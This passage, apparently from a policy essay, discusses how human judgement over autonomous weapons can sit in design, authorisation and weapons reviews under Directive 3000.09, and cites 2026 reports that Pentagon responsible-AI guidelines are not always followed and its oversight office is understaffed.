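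A third group would put most human judgement into design and authorisation, when people have time to think. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, discuss design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life as well as meaningful human control. Lyons, Clark and colleagues would have people learn a system's goals and limits through training in varied scenarios, and treat the human as its partner instead of its overseer. Much of Directive 3000.09 takes this third approach, the only one of the three that fits a one-second gun pass.

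Its main weakness is that the people who authorise a weapon cannot foresee every situation in which it will act. They can reduce this problem by approving the weapon only for a narrow task, area and period, and by watching for changes after it enters service. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), which discusses how to improve weapons reviews, starts from the point that battlefield technology now changes very quickly. A review that takes a year may therefore approve a version that nobody flies any more, but if every new version is reviewed, each review may have to be brief.

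Early judgement also protects people only if somebody exercises it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's responsible use of AI. Officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026: *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February (Oliverio, 2026: *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That office does not give the senior approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires, so its vacancies do not mean that autonomous weapons are escaping review, but they do make it harder to argue that careful work beforehand can replace a supervisor who has no time to intervene.
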